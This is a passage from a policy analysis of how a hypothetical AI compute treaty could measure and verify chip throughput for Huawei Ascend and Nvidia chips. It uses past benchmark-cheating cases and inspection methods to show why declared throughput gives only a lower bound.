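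Huawei's 30% MFU for Pangu is also a doubtful guide to other models because the company chose the model's shape to suit the chip. In Huawei's own simulations, other shapes performed up to a quarter worse. CTyun's 44.2% is almost four times the 11.67% of the untuned DeepSeek recipe, though both come from Ascends of the same design family. Part of the gap comes from the difference between a dense model and a mixture of experts, which also halved MFU on the H100 in He and colleagues' tests. The rest comes from tuning. A treaty body can separate the two effects only by tuning each reference model on both chips before it measures the ratio.

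## How benchmarks have been manipulated, and why a treaty reverses the incentive

A chip's benchmark score depends heavily on the engineers who tune the chip for the test, and they usually work for someone with a stake in the result. Companies that sell hardware want high scores because buyers use them to compare products, and some companies have used tricks to get them. Benchmark organizations wrote many of their rules in response. A treaty that measured chips by delivered throughput would reverse this incentive, because the slower a country's chips appeared, the more of them it could own.

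### Nvidia's drivers and 3DMark03

The benchmark program 3DMark03 scored computers by how fast they drew a fixed set of game-like scenes. Its publisher, Futuremark, gave paying members of a test programme a version with a camera they could steer. In spring 2003, some of them moved the camera off its standard path on computers with Nvidia graphics cards and found that the sky was smeared in one scene and stopped abruptly in another.

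According to Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003), Nvidia's driver, the software that passes a program's instructions to the graphics chip, recognized parts of 3DMark03 in eight ways and then skipped or replaced work the program had requested. In one scene it cut off the sky just outside the standard camera's view. It also replaced the code that drew the water with code that needed less computation, which more than doubled the early frame rate on some systems and produced a similar but not identical picture.

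Futuremark confirmed this by making trivial edits to its own program, such as swapping two storage slots in the code. The edits changed neither the picture nor the amount of work, but the driver no longer recognized the program. The score of a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell 19.4%, from 5,806 to 4,679. Futuremark reported the drop as 24.1% because it divided the difference by the lower score. A card from Nvidia's rival ATI lost 1.9%, almost all of it in one scene, so Futuremark concluded that ATI's driver recognized that scene too. Futuremark then released the edited program as an update.

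Ten days after the audit, Futuremark withdrew the word "cheat". It called the driver's design "an application specific optimization" in a statement reproduced in TweakPC's *Futuremark und NVIDIA* (2003). It also accepted that each graphics chip has its own best way of running a program, and said it might allow for that in future benchmarks. The Register (2003) contrasted the statement with the audit, which had described the cheating as "totally different from optimisation". But Futuremark kept the update in place, because 3DMark03 did not permit any change to the workload.

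In September, Futuremark (2003) published rules that banned drivers from detecting 3DMark, directly or indirectly, and from using data gathered from it. It still accepted optimizations that help programs in general, provided the rendered image matched a mathematical reference. A treaty test would raise the same question of which optimizations to allow, since a kernel written for DeepSeek-V4's sparse attention is also an optimization for one application.

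### Huawei's phones and 3DMark

Fifteen years later, Huawei's phones treated the same benchmark differently from other programs. *UL Delists Huawei Devices Due To Inaccurate Benchmarks* (Frumusanu, 2018) explains how the hardware review site AnandTech discovered this. Huawei's 2018 models limited their power use to about 4 to 4.5 watts during demanding 3D graphics, which also limited their speed. The firmware exempted a list of known benchmark programs from this limit.

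By then Futuremark belonged to UL, a company that tests and certifies products for safety. UL (2018) ran the public version of 3DMark on three of the phones and compared it with a private version that contained identical tests but that manufacturers could not get. Scores from the public version were up to 47% higher, so UL concluded that the phones recognized the app by its name. It removed those three models from its rankings, along with a fourth based on AnandTech's tests.

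Huawei settled the matter by promising all users access to the "Performance Mode" that its phones had been using for benchmarks, and did not have to make the phones slower on 3DMark. Android Authority (2018) quoted a joint statement in which UL and Huawei called the delisting temporary and said the scores would return once users had that mode.

The practice has continued elsewhere. UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026) describes a gaming phone whose scores were up to 24% higher when it recognized 3DMark by name. Parts of its surface passed 50°C in UL's tests. The manufacturer, Nubia, argued that a benchmark indicates potential performance under "controlled, high-load conditions", as Android Authority's *These gaming phones got busted for cheating* (2026) reported. This is a poor defence for a phone, because buyers want to know how it will run their games, but it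 would be close to the right definition for a treaty, because a cap has to cover what the hardware can do when its owner pushes it.

The Nvidia and Huawei cases involve consumer products and are years old, so they are weak evidence of how either company would behave in a treaty test. But they give a sense of scale, since a power setting produced a 47% difference, nearly as large as the difference between an MFU of 30% and one of 20%.

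### Intel's compiler and the SPEC results

Rules against detecting a benchmark by name do not cover a subtler method, in which the supplier writes software that suits one test program extremely well. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, publishes CPU 2017, a benchmark for ordinary processors. One half measures speed on whole-number arithmetic, with ten programs in each set of tests. One of these programs, xalancbmk, converts documents from one format to another.

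In February 2024 SPEC added a notice to many old results obtained with Intel's compiler, such as one for a Supermicro server with two Intel processors (SPEC, 2023). SPEC ruled that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up xalancbmk with a change that would help few other programs. It stopped publishing results that rely on the change but left the old ones up for historical reference. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported the notices, and Tom's Hardware later put the number of affected results at more than 2,600.

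The optimization's effect is visible in published scores, although SPEC's notice doesn't explain how it found the problem. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared two servers with 60-core Intel processors. The newer server had faster processors of almost the same design and used a newer compiler without the optimization. It scored higher on nine of the ten programs but clearly lower on xalancbmk.

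ServeTheHome estimated that the optimization raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage, which is consistent with how the score is calculated. The Supermicro server's overall score of 961 is the geometric mean of its ten results, so even a compiler that doubled the speed of one program would raise it by only 7%. In a treaty test with a few heavily weighted workloads, speeding up one of them would raise the score much more.

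In its rules for CPU 2026, the successor to CPU 2017, SPEC bans "benchmark specials", methods tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they would not reasonably apply to independently written software. A compiler that recognizes a SPEC program by its name or file path fails immediately. A company can show that a method is legitimate by demonstrating that it speeds up at least one independent, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with and without it. If the evidence is mixed, SPEC applies further criteria that require judgement.

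### Why the treaty's incentive points the other way

A country's allowance under a delivered-throughput rule comes from a division:

chips allowed = capped throughput ÷ measured throughput per chip

A company that sells chips wants their measured performance to be high, but a country that owns chips under a treaty cap wants it to be low, because halving the figure doubles the number of chips the country may own.

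Benchmark rules do little about a tester who wants a low figure. SPEC assumes that testers are honest and employs no independent auditor. It relies on others being able to reproduce a result, which is a good safeguard against inflated claims. A low result is easy to reproduce, since anyone who runs the same slow software on the same chip will get it. Several other safeguards would actually help a country that wanted its chips to look slow:

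| Benchmark rule | Tester who wants a high score | Tester who wants a low score |
|---|---|---|
| If a tester runs a program twice, SPEC counts the slower run | A lucky fast run does not count | One slow run sets the score |
| SPEC accepts only production-quality software | Private prototypes cannot raise the score | The best unreleased software stays out of the score |
| SPEC requires a score with common compiler settings and makes the individually tuned score optional | Buyers see what they would get without special effort | The tester can leave out the tuned score |
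| MLPerf does not let an entry learn from less data than the reference version needs | Luck or excessive tuning cannot shorten the run | A run may use more data than the reference and take longer |
| MLPerf can reopen a published result if a correction would lower it by more than 5% | Errors that flatter the chip can be costly | Errors that slow the chip fall outside the rule |

Peer review would also become harder. An MLPerf reviewer only has to point to code that breaks a rule, but a reviewer who suspects a result is too low has to show that faster software could exist, and may have to write it. Nvidia's engineers would be well qualified to review results for Nvidia chips, but few people outside China have comparable experience with Ascends.

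MLPerf's ban on software that detects the benchmark would cover a program that slows down for a test as well as one that speeds up. But a chip can perform badly without such software. If a country had submitted the SLAI T-Rex team's untuned starting recipe, with its MFU of 11.67%, as its official test, the run would have been genuine and would have broken none of the rules in the table. An inspector could not have told from the result whether the engineers lacked the time, skill or will to do better.

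The rules against inflated scores would still matter, because each country would want the other's chips to look fast. If American engineers helped to tune Ascends for the test, they would have a motive to inflate the score, as Nvidia had in 2003. In the running example, an accurate MFU of 30% allows 185,500 Ascends for 100,000 H100s. Inflating the Ascend's score by as much as the 3DMark03 score was inflated would cut that to about 149,500. A treaty test therefore needs protection against a country understating the speed of its own chips or overstating the speed of the other's.

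### Software that lowered a result or hid one

Chip performance has been understated before, although for different motives. In a complaint issued against Intel on 16 December 2009, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2009) alleged that Intel had redesigned its compiler and software libraries in about 2003 to reduce the performance of competing processors, and that many of the changes "had no legitimate technical benefit". The rival chips stayed the same, but programs built with Intel's tools ran more slowly on them.

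The FTC also accused Intel of using the results to mislead buyers. It said Intel told customers and the public that software ran better on Intel processors than on competitors' without disclosing what Intel's compiler contributed to the difference. The FTC's final order records that Intel denied the charges. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether Intel had slowed the rival chips on purpose.

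The August 2010 settlement required Intel to tell software developers that its compilers discriminate between Intel and non-Intel chips and may not register all the features of non-Intel chips (FTC, 2010). Intel also had to reimburse software companies that wanted to rebuild their programs with a different compiler. Smith (2010), in *Intel Settles With the FTC*, put the cost at $10 million for the reimbursement fund and $2 million for technical consultants to monitor compliance over ten years. The settlement included no fine.

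In the Intel case, the software supplier gained if someone else's chips looked slow, but under a treaty the supplier's government would gain if the supplier's own chips looked slow. Huawei makes both the Ascend and CANN, so a test of Ascends would depend on a compiler from a company under the tested country's jurisdiction. China would face the same problem with Nvidia and CUDA.

Nvidia has openly slowed its own chips on a chosen task. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that the company wanted gamers to have. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver for the new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect specific attributes of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the card's hash rate, or mining speed, by around 50%. Nvidia launched a separate line of cards for miners at the same time. Later that year, it extended the limit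 to newly manufactured RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards (Wuebbling, 2021, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*).

Nvidia announced the limiter in advance, so nobody had reason to mistake the lower hash rate for the chip's natural speed. The limiter did not change the peak performance of the card's arithmetic units. An outsider who knew only the measured hash rate would have underestimated the hardware by about half, while a test on games would have shown nothing unusual. A manufacturer can therefore reduce throughput on one workload and leave others alone, so a treaty test built on a few known reference models could understate a chip's performance.

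Volkswagen's incentives were the closest to those under a treaty, because the company faced a legal limit and wanted a low reading. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software on certain diesel vehicles that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level.

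The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first notice of violation to Volkswagen on 18 September 2015, covering four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Cars with the software had therefore been on sale for several years and had met the standard in laboratories throughout. The laboratory readings were accurate, but the cars behaved differently under test conditions.

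Testing a chip under a treaty could be harder in one respect than testing a car, because a regulator can buy a car and drive it on public roads, but a country's fastest training software may run only inside its own data centres. Volkswagen had to hide a difference between test and road emissions in the cars it sold, whereas a country that wanted a low throughput figure might need only to test with software it doesn't use for real work.

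### A test result is a lower bound

A run at 20% of peak proves that the chip can reach at least 20% on that workload, but other software might do better. To prove that the chip could never exceed 20%, a tester would have to show that no program could do better, including programs nobody has written yet.

A buyer who needs a certain speed can rely on a lower bound, but a treaty body that enforces a cap needs an upper bound, because it has to know that the permitted chips will not do more than the agreed amount of work. Measured throughput provides only a lower bound, even if both countries were entirely honest, because their software would keep improving.

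Averaging ten runs of the test reduces random variation, but all ten use the same software, so the average is still a lower bound on what the chip can do. The same is true of a longer run or a larger cluster.

The upper bound has to come from the hardware. In the running example, an Ascend 910C has an assumed peak of 800 TFLOPS. If its owner demonstrates an MFU of 20%, the test shows that the chip can deliver at least 160 TFLOPS, and the peak limits it to 800. The practical limit is probably nearer 40 or 45% of peak, or 320 to 360 TFLOPS, but that is still about twice what the owner demonstrated.

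Most quantities in older arms control agreements do not depend on the owner's effort in this way. A warship displaces the same amount of water however well its crew performs, and the number of missiles does not change with how the owner operates them. Peak performance is closer to these quantities than delivered throughput is, since it stays the same however well the owner runs the chip.

### What an understatement is worth

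Suppose that the 910Cs in the running example really run at an MFU of 30%, but their owner demonstrates only 20%. The cap is the delivered throughput of 100,000 H100s at an MFU of 45%, or 44.53 million TFLOPS. The treaty body would calculate:

counted throughput per Ascend = 800 × 0.20 = 160 TFLOPS

Ascends allowed = 44.53 million ÷ 160 = about 278,300

actual throughput = 278,300 × 800 × 0.30 = 66.8 million TFLOPS

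The Ascends would do 1.5 times the work the treaty intended. An honest test would have allowed 185,500 Ascends, so the false figure would allow about 92,800 extra chips, or six weeks of Huawei's production at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 rate.

The excess equals the true MFU divided by the demonstrated MFU, whatever the size of the cap:

| Demonstrated MFU | Counted per Ascend | Ascends allowed | Actual work relative to the cap |
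|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 240 TFLOPS | 185,500 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 200 TFLOPS | 222,600 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 160 TFLOPS | 278,300 | 1.5 |
| 15% | 120 TFLOPS | 371,100 | 2.0 |

The last row corresponds to a limiter as strong as the one Nvidia used against Ethereum mining. A peak-based rule would allow 123,700 Ascends in every row, because it would not use the owner's test.

Later software improvements would increase the excess. If the true MFU rose from 30% to 40% after signing, the 278,300 Ascends would deliver 89.1 million TFLOPS, twice the cap. Further gains would be possible because the Ascends' combined peak would be 2.25 times that of the H100s from the start.

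An owner could also understate its chips' throughput on one workload and test honestly on the rest. In the earlier illustration comparing the Ascend 950DT with the B300, pretraining had a weight of 60% and a ratio of nine to one. If the Ascends' owner understated their pretraining throughput by a third, the measured ratio would be 13.5 to one. The combined exchange rate would rise from 6.9 to 9.6, and the allowance for 100,000 B300s would rise from 690,000 Ascends to 960,000. The gain from understating a workload grows with its weight, and pretraining's weight here is six times that of xalancbmk in SPEC's benchmark, which counts for only a tenth of the score.

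The owner of the H100s has a similar motive. If the treaty allows enough Ascends to match 100,000 H100s, and the H100s' owner demonstrates 30% instead of 45%, the allowance falls from 185,500 to 123,700. It returns to 185,500 if the Ascends' owner also understates by a third, but neither side could count on the other to understate by the same proportion.

The errors would not cancel if the treaty fixed the cap as a number, 44.53 million delivered TFLOPS for each side. Each country could then raise its own allowance by understating its chips' throughput. If both understated it by a third, one could hold 150,000 H100s and the other 278,300 Ascends. They would still be equal, but each would have one and a half times the intended capacity.

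Understating a chip's performance helps a country only if the cap is what limits its stock of chips. A country that could not make or buy 185,500 Ascends would gain nothing from permission to own 278,300. A country that could get the extra chips would still have to pay for them, and for the electricity and buildings they need. These costs matter less to a government that thinks it is in a race and is already buying every chip it can get.

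Chip companies also have commercial reasons to publish high figures, which makes a low official one harder to defend. Huawei has claimed an MFU of 41% on 10,000 chips. If China demonstrated 20% in a treaty test, the other side could cite that claim, though China could truthfully reply that Huawei had measured a different model. The Chinese government might prefer that Huawei stop publishing such figures, but customers comparing Ascends with Nvidia's chips would notice if it did.

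## How a declared throughput figure could be checked

Suppose China declares that its Ascend 910Cs run at an MFU of 20%, when the engineers who use them get 30%. A treaty body that doubts the declaration could test some of the chips, let American engineers tune the code, calculate what the hardware should achieve, look at published training runs, or read the logs of actual runs. China could ask for the same checks on Nvidia chips. Any test gives only a lower bound, so a result above 20% would disprove the declaration, but a result of 20% or less would not confirm it.

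### Testing sampled chips in a neutral laboratory

A laboratory test needs a few servers and the reference workload. Inspectors would have to pick the chips from the racks themselves, because chips with similar names can differ widely. *AscSpMM* (2026), a paper on matrix kernels, lists the Ascend 910B3 at a peak of 313 TFLOPS with a memory bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes a second. *Ascend-SpMM* (2026), a paper on the same kind of kernel, lists the Ascend chip in Huawei's Atlas 800I A2 server at 280 TFLOPS and 800 gigabytes a second. The Atlas chip would run a memory-bound job about half as fast. A country that sent only those chips to the laboratory could halve its measured inference throughput without changing the software.

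Random sampling makes it risky to hide a faster variant among the declared chips. If one chip in ten is the faster variant, a random sample of 30 has about a 4% chance of including none.

The laboratory would also need its own way to time jobs. Both *AscSpMM* and *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) time their kernels with msprof, a profiling tool that Huawei supplies. Inspectors who distrust Huawei could instead time the whole job from outside the server.

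Outsiders can already test Ascends to some extent. SemiAnalysis recorded the 950DT on an early sample about two months before the chip was due on Huawei's cloud service, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design*.

The result of a laboratory test depends on the software the laboratory runs. If the owner supplies code that reaches only 20% of peak throughput, the laboratory will measure 20%. It could run the best public code instead, but that would reveal an understated figure only if the public code is faster than the owner's. A test on a few servers also misses the losses that appear when thousands of chips work together.

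### Letting the rival's engineers tune the code

American engineers have a motive to make Ascends look fast, and the treaty body could use it by giving them the chips, Huawei's compiler and documentation, and a fixed number of weeks. If they reached an MFU of 30% and the model still met its quality target, the declared 20% would be too low, regardless of anyone's motives.

Engineers could speed up some kernels far more than others. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang et al., 2026) reports 324 TFLOPS for FP16 matrix multiplication on one of the 910C's two dies. That is 85.5% of the peak of the die's matrix units, so this kernel could be sped up by at most about 17%. Kernels for less familiar operations can have far more room for improvement. *Ascend-SpMM* reports a kernel for sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros, that ran on average 13 to 21 times as fast as the best existing Ascend kernel,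 depending on the settings. Ordinary language models hardly use this operation, but the result gives an idea of how slow an untuned kernel can be.

If the engineers failed, the treaty body would learn little, because the engineers would depend on tools made by a company under the other side's jurisdiction. The alternatives are weak. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* left Triton-Ascend, a compiler for writing kernels, out of its comparison because its kernels were far slower than those in Huawei's own library. Expert help would not guarantee success either. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek had Huawei's engineers on site during its failed R2 run.

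Success would also cause a problem, because the American engineers would have written faster software for China's chips. If they handed it over, they would help a rival, and if they kept it, China could not check it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND and others, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a similar arrangement in which the verifying side helps the other reach an efficient MFU. They accept that this is technology transfer but expect the gains to be limited, since training runs commonly reach about 50% already. The 50% figure looks optimistic for mixture-of-experts models, given that Reflection got 21% for Beam in steady running.

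### Calculating an attainable rate with the roofline model

A calculation needs no code from the owner. The roofline model, a standard tool in computer engineering, estimates how fast a chip could run a given step from its arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth:

attainable rate = the lower of (arithmetic speed) and (operations per byte × memory bandwidth)

Operations per byte, or operational intensity, is the amount of arithmetic that a step does for each byte it loads from or writes to memory. *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026) works through an example with an imaginary chip that has a peak of 10 TFLOPS, a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes a second, and links to other chips that carry 0.5 terabytes a second. The limits for three steps are:

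| Step | Operations per byte | Memory limit | Arithmetic limit | Attainable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 TFLOPS | 10 TFLOPS | 4 TFLOPS |
| B | 20 | 40 TFLOPS | 10 TFLOPS | 10 TFLOPS |
| C, which also sends 1 TB to other chips | 10 | 20 TFLOPS | 10 TFLOPS | 1 TFLOPS |

Step C has 2 trillion operations, which would take 0.2 seconds, but the transfer takes 2 seconds. The links therefore limit the step to 1 TFLOPS.

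Xue and colleagues give each die of the Ascend 910C a matrix peak of 378.9 TFLOPS and a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. At that peak, memory bandwidth limits throughput below 237 operations per byte, and arithmetic limits it above that. By their formula, multiplying two square FP16 matrices with N rows takes N ÷ 4 operations per byte, so arithmetic is the limit once N exceeds about 950. Multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers in FP32 takes only about half an operation per byte, so the roofline is 0.8 TFLOPS, about 1% of the die's FP32 matrix peak.

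Xue and colleagues measured 0.7 to 1.5 TFLOPS on such kernels, and one kernel ran above the roofline. They explain that it reused data already in on-chip memory, which their simple model does not account for. A treaty body therefore could not treat a simple roofline as an upper limit on throughput. It would have to model each level of memory or use the chip's peak throughput as the limit.

A whole training step is harder to estimate than a kernel. Suppose, for illustration, that each step gives a 910C 324 trillion operations of matrix work, memory-bound work that moves 640 gigabytes, and 0.3 seconds of communication. At the rates that Xue and colleagues report for its two dies, the chip needs:

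matrix work: 324 trillion ÷ 648 TFLOPS = 0.5 seconds

memory-bound work: 0.64 TB ÷ 3.2 TB/s = 0.2 seconds

communication: 0.3 seconds

If the chip does these one after another, the step takes a second and the chip delivers 324 TFLOPS, or 41% of the running example's 800 TFLOPS. If the software overlaps them perfectly, the step takes half a second and the chip delivers 648 TFLOPS, or 81%. These estimates differ by a factor of two, and the real figure could be below 41% if kernels run below their roofline. An owner who had declared 20% could blame poor overlap and slow kernels, and the calculation could not disprove that.

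The roofline is more useful for raising suspicion. *AscSpMM* lists the Nvidia A100 at 312 TFLOPS and 1,555 gigabytes a second, both within 3% of the 910B3's figures, so the roofline predicts that the two chips will perform almost equally on any single-chip job. If a test found that two 910B3s were needed to match one A100, the cause would have to be something the model leaves out, such as the kernels, the on-chip memory or deliberate slowing, and inspectors would know to ask for an explanation.

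### What published runs reveal: LongCat 2.0

Anyone can examine published training runs, but developers often leave out the figures an inspector would want. For example, The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reported Meituan's announcement that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 domestic chips, but the company did not name the chip.

Cunningham inferred that Meituan used the 910B or a comparable chip because Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800. TechRadar reports that this shortage became the main bottleneck in training. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* describes the hardware as widely inferred to be 910C-class, with about twice the 910B's peak performance. The 910C has more memory than the H800, so Cunningham's inference fits Meituan's remark better, but both are guesses.

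The size of the job is clearer, at about 10²⁵ operations. The duration follows from:

days = operations ÷ (chips × peak × MFU × productive share of time × 86,400 seconds)

Cunningham borrowed the MFU of 30% from Huawei, and he had to assume how much time Meituan lost to failures, so he took 40 to 75% of the time as productive. His estimate of 33 days is about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or an average of 68 TFLOPS delivered per chip over the whole run. Other reasonable assumptions give very different answers. If the chip peaks at 400 TFLOPS and the MFU is between 20 and 40%, the run took between 19 and 72 days, and each chip delivered between 32 and 120 TFLOPS.

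Meituan's own account of the total doesn't settle the matter, because a copy of the model card on Hugging Face, *LongCat-2.0*, gives only "millions of accelerator-hours" for pretraining. Cunningham considers his figure of 1.7 million accelerator-days consistent with Meituan's report, but that is about 41 million accelerator-hours. If the card means fewer than ten million, each chip must have delivered at least 280 TFLOPS, or 70% of the fastest 910B's peak. That would be extraordinary for a mixture-of-experts model, so the card probably uses "millions" loosely or has the wrong unit.

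A start date and an end date would have been more useful than all these inferences. If Meituan had confirmed a 33-day run, anyone could have divided 10²⁵ operations by 50,000 chips and 33 days to get 70 TFLOPS per chip, without knowing the chip's name or its MFU. XYZ Labs reports instead that MFU improved by a factor of 1.5, without giving the starting value, so the rise could have been from 20 to 30% or from 30 to 45%.

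Even a fully documented run would give only a lower bound, and developers choose which runs to publish.

### Inspecting records from real runs

Training software logs how long each step takes, how many tokens it processes, and when the job crashes. With these logs and a list of the chips in use, an inspector could calculate throughput on real work rather than in a staged test. The inspector could also check the figures against each other, as with the two estimates for Beam's pretraining. If China declared 20% and its logs showed 30% on a similar model, the declaration would be hard to defend.

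The owner could respond by showing only its slow runs, so inspectors would need records that account for nearly all of the chips' time. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. One of their methods converts each declared workload into the chip-hours it should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU)

The method relies on an MFU that the owner has reason to understate. Suppose 10,000 Ascends run for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours. Inspectors assume an MFU of 30%, but the owner has reached 40%. The owner declares a run of 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which took 5.4 million chip-hours, but the inspectors' formula gives 7.2 million, so every hour seems accounted for. The other 1.8 million chip-hours are enough for a secret run of about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

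Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to assume a high MFU, close to the best that anyone could achieve in practice. They still expect significant error bars, since a chip's utilization can vary from below 1% to around 90% depending on the workload, hardware and software.

Power meters would be of limited help, because a chip uses electricity even for calculations it repeats needlessly. An owner could run code padded with unnecessary work whenever inspectors were recording, and the chip would look busy while producing fewer tokens. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting the code for unused computations, though they consider padding one of the harder attacks to counter. They also suggest measuring at random times, or so often that slowing the chips before each measurement would be impractical.

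Engineers who work on a training run know how fast it goes. Baker and colleagues propose private interviews in which staff compare their employer's declarations with what they know. An engineer who sees 240 tokens a second on the dashboard every day would recognize that a declared figure of 160 was too low. But a government could limit that knowledge to a few loyal people, and Baker and colleagues are unsure how well interviews would work against a determined state.

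### The cost in secrets

Inspectors who read training code and logs would learn a lot besides the throughput. They could learn what the developers have discovered from the model's design. They would also see the kernels, which may have taken months to write and which a competitor could copy. The cluster's layout shows how the chips connect, which would help someone plan sabotage.

The throughput figure is sensitive. If a rival knew that China had 185,500 Ascends delivering 240 TFLOPS each, it could calculate that they would finish a run the size of LongCat's in under three days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers having a mutually trusted data centre re-run part of a declared workload and report only whether it matches. A major downside is that the check requires access to code, which in some futures could be as sensitive as the location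 of nuclear weapons.

Confidential Computing, a security feature of some chips, might reduce how much the owner has to reveal. Each side encrypts its data and gives access only to a specific program that both have examined. The hardware keeps the data from leaking while the program runs, and a digital signature confirms which program produced the result. In a throughput test, the owner's model and kernels could stay encrypted and the program could release only the number of tokens per second. Baker and colleagues report that Nvidia and Huawei have both implemented or announced versions of the feature, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential model evaluations with such technology.

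They doubt that the current versions would withstand an attack by a state. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. To test Ascends, the United States would also have to trust a feature built by Huawei, and China would have to trust one built by Nvidia to test Nvidia's chips. Engineers often cannot fix hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

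A trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides guard, would avoid relying on the security of the owner's chips, but it would be too small to show how thousands of chips perform together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without a processor that both sides trust. The records could help inspectors confirm that the logs they see are complete. They would provide raw evidence of compute use, but other checks would have to establish whether the declared work was correct.

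None of these proposals would reveal a faster program that the owner never submitted. A confidential mode could slightly lower the measured throughput, because security often reduces performance, as Baker and colleagues note.

### The burden and the tightness of the bound

Checking a peak specification also exposes some secrets, because inspectors have to count a chip's cores and measure its clock speed, and may have to photograph the die. But they need no model, training code or cluster, and they examine each variant only once unless the manufacturer changes it. A throughput check with three workloads, four cluster sizes and ten runs of each combination would take 120 runs per chip variant, and the treaty body would have to repeat them as the software improved.

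The running example gives a sense of how tight the result could be. The last column of the table holds the H100s at an MFU of 45%, or 445 TFLOPS each:

| Evidence about the 910C | Throughput per chip | Ascends that would match 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's test, MFU of 20% | At least 160 TFLOPS | 278,300 |
| Successful tuning by outsiders, MFU of 30% | At least 240 TFLOPS | 185,500 |
| About the best MFU reported on large Ascend clusters, 45% | Probably at most 360 TFLOPS | 123,700 |
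| Measured matrix rate on both dies | Very unlikely to exceed 648 TFLOPS | 68,700 |
| Peak | Never more than 800 TFLOPS | 55,700 |

With good access, the treaty body could probably place the chip between 240 and 360 TFLOPS, a factor of 1.5. If the owner provided only its own test, the range would be 160 to 360, a factor of 2.25. The upper figure of 360 is a judgement based on what developers have reported so far, and new software could raise throughput above it. The H100's throughput is uncertain too. If its MFU is between 45 and 55%, the exchange rate could be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.27 Ascends per H100, even with good access.

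These ranges describe what the chips could deliver with any software. Repeated runs of a fixed model and code can measure throughput to within about 1%, but only for the code the owner chose to bring. By comparison, the published peaks of the 910C differ by only about 6%, and checking its active cores and clock speed would remove most of that difference.

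## Whether a peak-based rule is unfair to the side with weaker software

Inspectors can establish a chip's peak performance much more precisely than its delivered throughput, but a precise rule can still be unfair. If Chinese engineers get less work out of the same peak than American engineers do, a cap that equates peaks leaves China with less usable compute. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have argued in public whether this would make a compute treaty unfair. The argument is simple to set out, and Chinese negotiators would probably raise it:

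1. A cap should leave both sides with equal usable compute.
2. Ascend owners get less usable compute than Nvidia owners from the same peak performance.
3. A peak-based rule therefore leaves China with less than its fair share.

In the running example, the 123,700 Ascends that the peak rule allows deliver two-thirds of the throughput of the 100,000 H100s. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, about the size of LongCat 2.0, would take 2.6 days on the H100s and 3.9 on the Ascends. This gap comes entirely from the assumed MFUs, 30% for the Ascends and 45% for the H100s. Using the Ascend's listed peak of 752 TFLOPS instead of 800 would not change it, because China would be allowed proportionally more chips.

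### Whether Ascend owners really get less

The MFUs in the example are assumptions, but the published ratios from earlier sections allow a rough check. The last column of the table divides the peak-based rate by the delivered rate, which gives the Ascends' output as a share of the Nvidia chips' output at equal total peak.

| Workload | Chips | Ascends per Nvidia chip, by peak | Ascends per Nvidia chip, delivered | Ascends' share of Nvidia's output |
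|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (assumed) | 910C and H100 | 1.24 | 1.86 | 67% |
| Frontier training, modelled by Cunningham | 950DT and GB300 | 5 | 8 to 10 | 50 to 63% |
| Training a small model, measured by He and colleagues | Ascend 910 (if a 910B3) and H100 | 3.16 | 3.5 to 3.8 | about 83 to 90% |
| Unspecified inference, press report of DeepSeek's tests | 910C and H100 | 1.32 | 1.67 | 79% |
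| Serving V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek's figures | 950DT and Blackwell | 5.9 | 2.4 to 3.3 | about 180 to 250% |

The evidence supports the complaint for training, although the size of the shortfall is uncertain and the largest estimate comes from modeling. For serving users on the newest chips, China would get about twice the American side's output under equal peaks. DeepSeek's figures cover two hours of a workload that suits Huawei, so the true advantage may be smaller. Even so, a negotiator could not claim that a peak rule disadvantages Ascend owners on every task.

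The number format also affects the peak-based rate. The B300 has five times the 950DT's peak in FP8 and 6.75 times in FP4, so 100,000 B300s would equal 500,000 Ascends in FP8 or 675,000 in FP4. Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, written for the US think tank Institute for Progress, reported that frontier laboratories mostly computed in FP8 even on Blackwell chips. They knew of no company that trained large models in FP4 in a way that used the extra speed. If that is still true, a rate based on FP4 would give China 175,000 extra Ascends to offset FP4 speed that American training runs do not use. The Ascends' share in Cunningham's frontier training estimate would rise from 50–63% to 68–84%.

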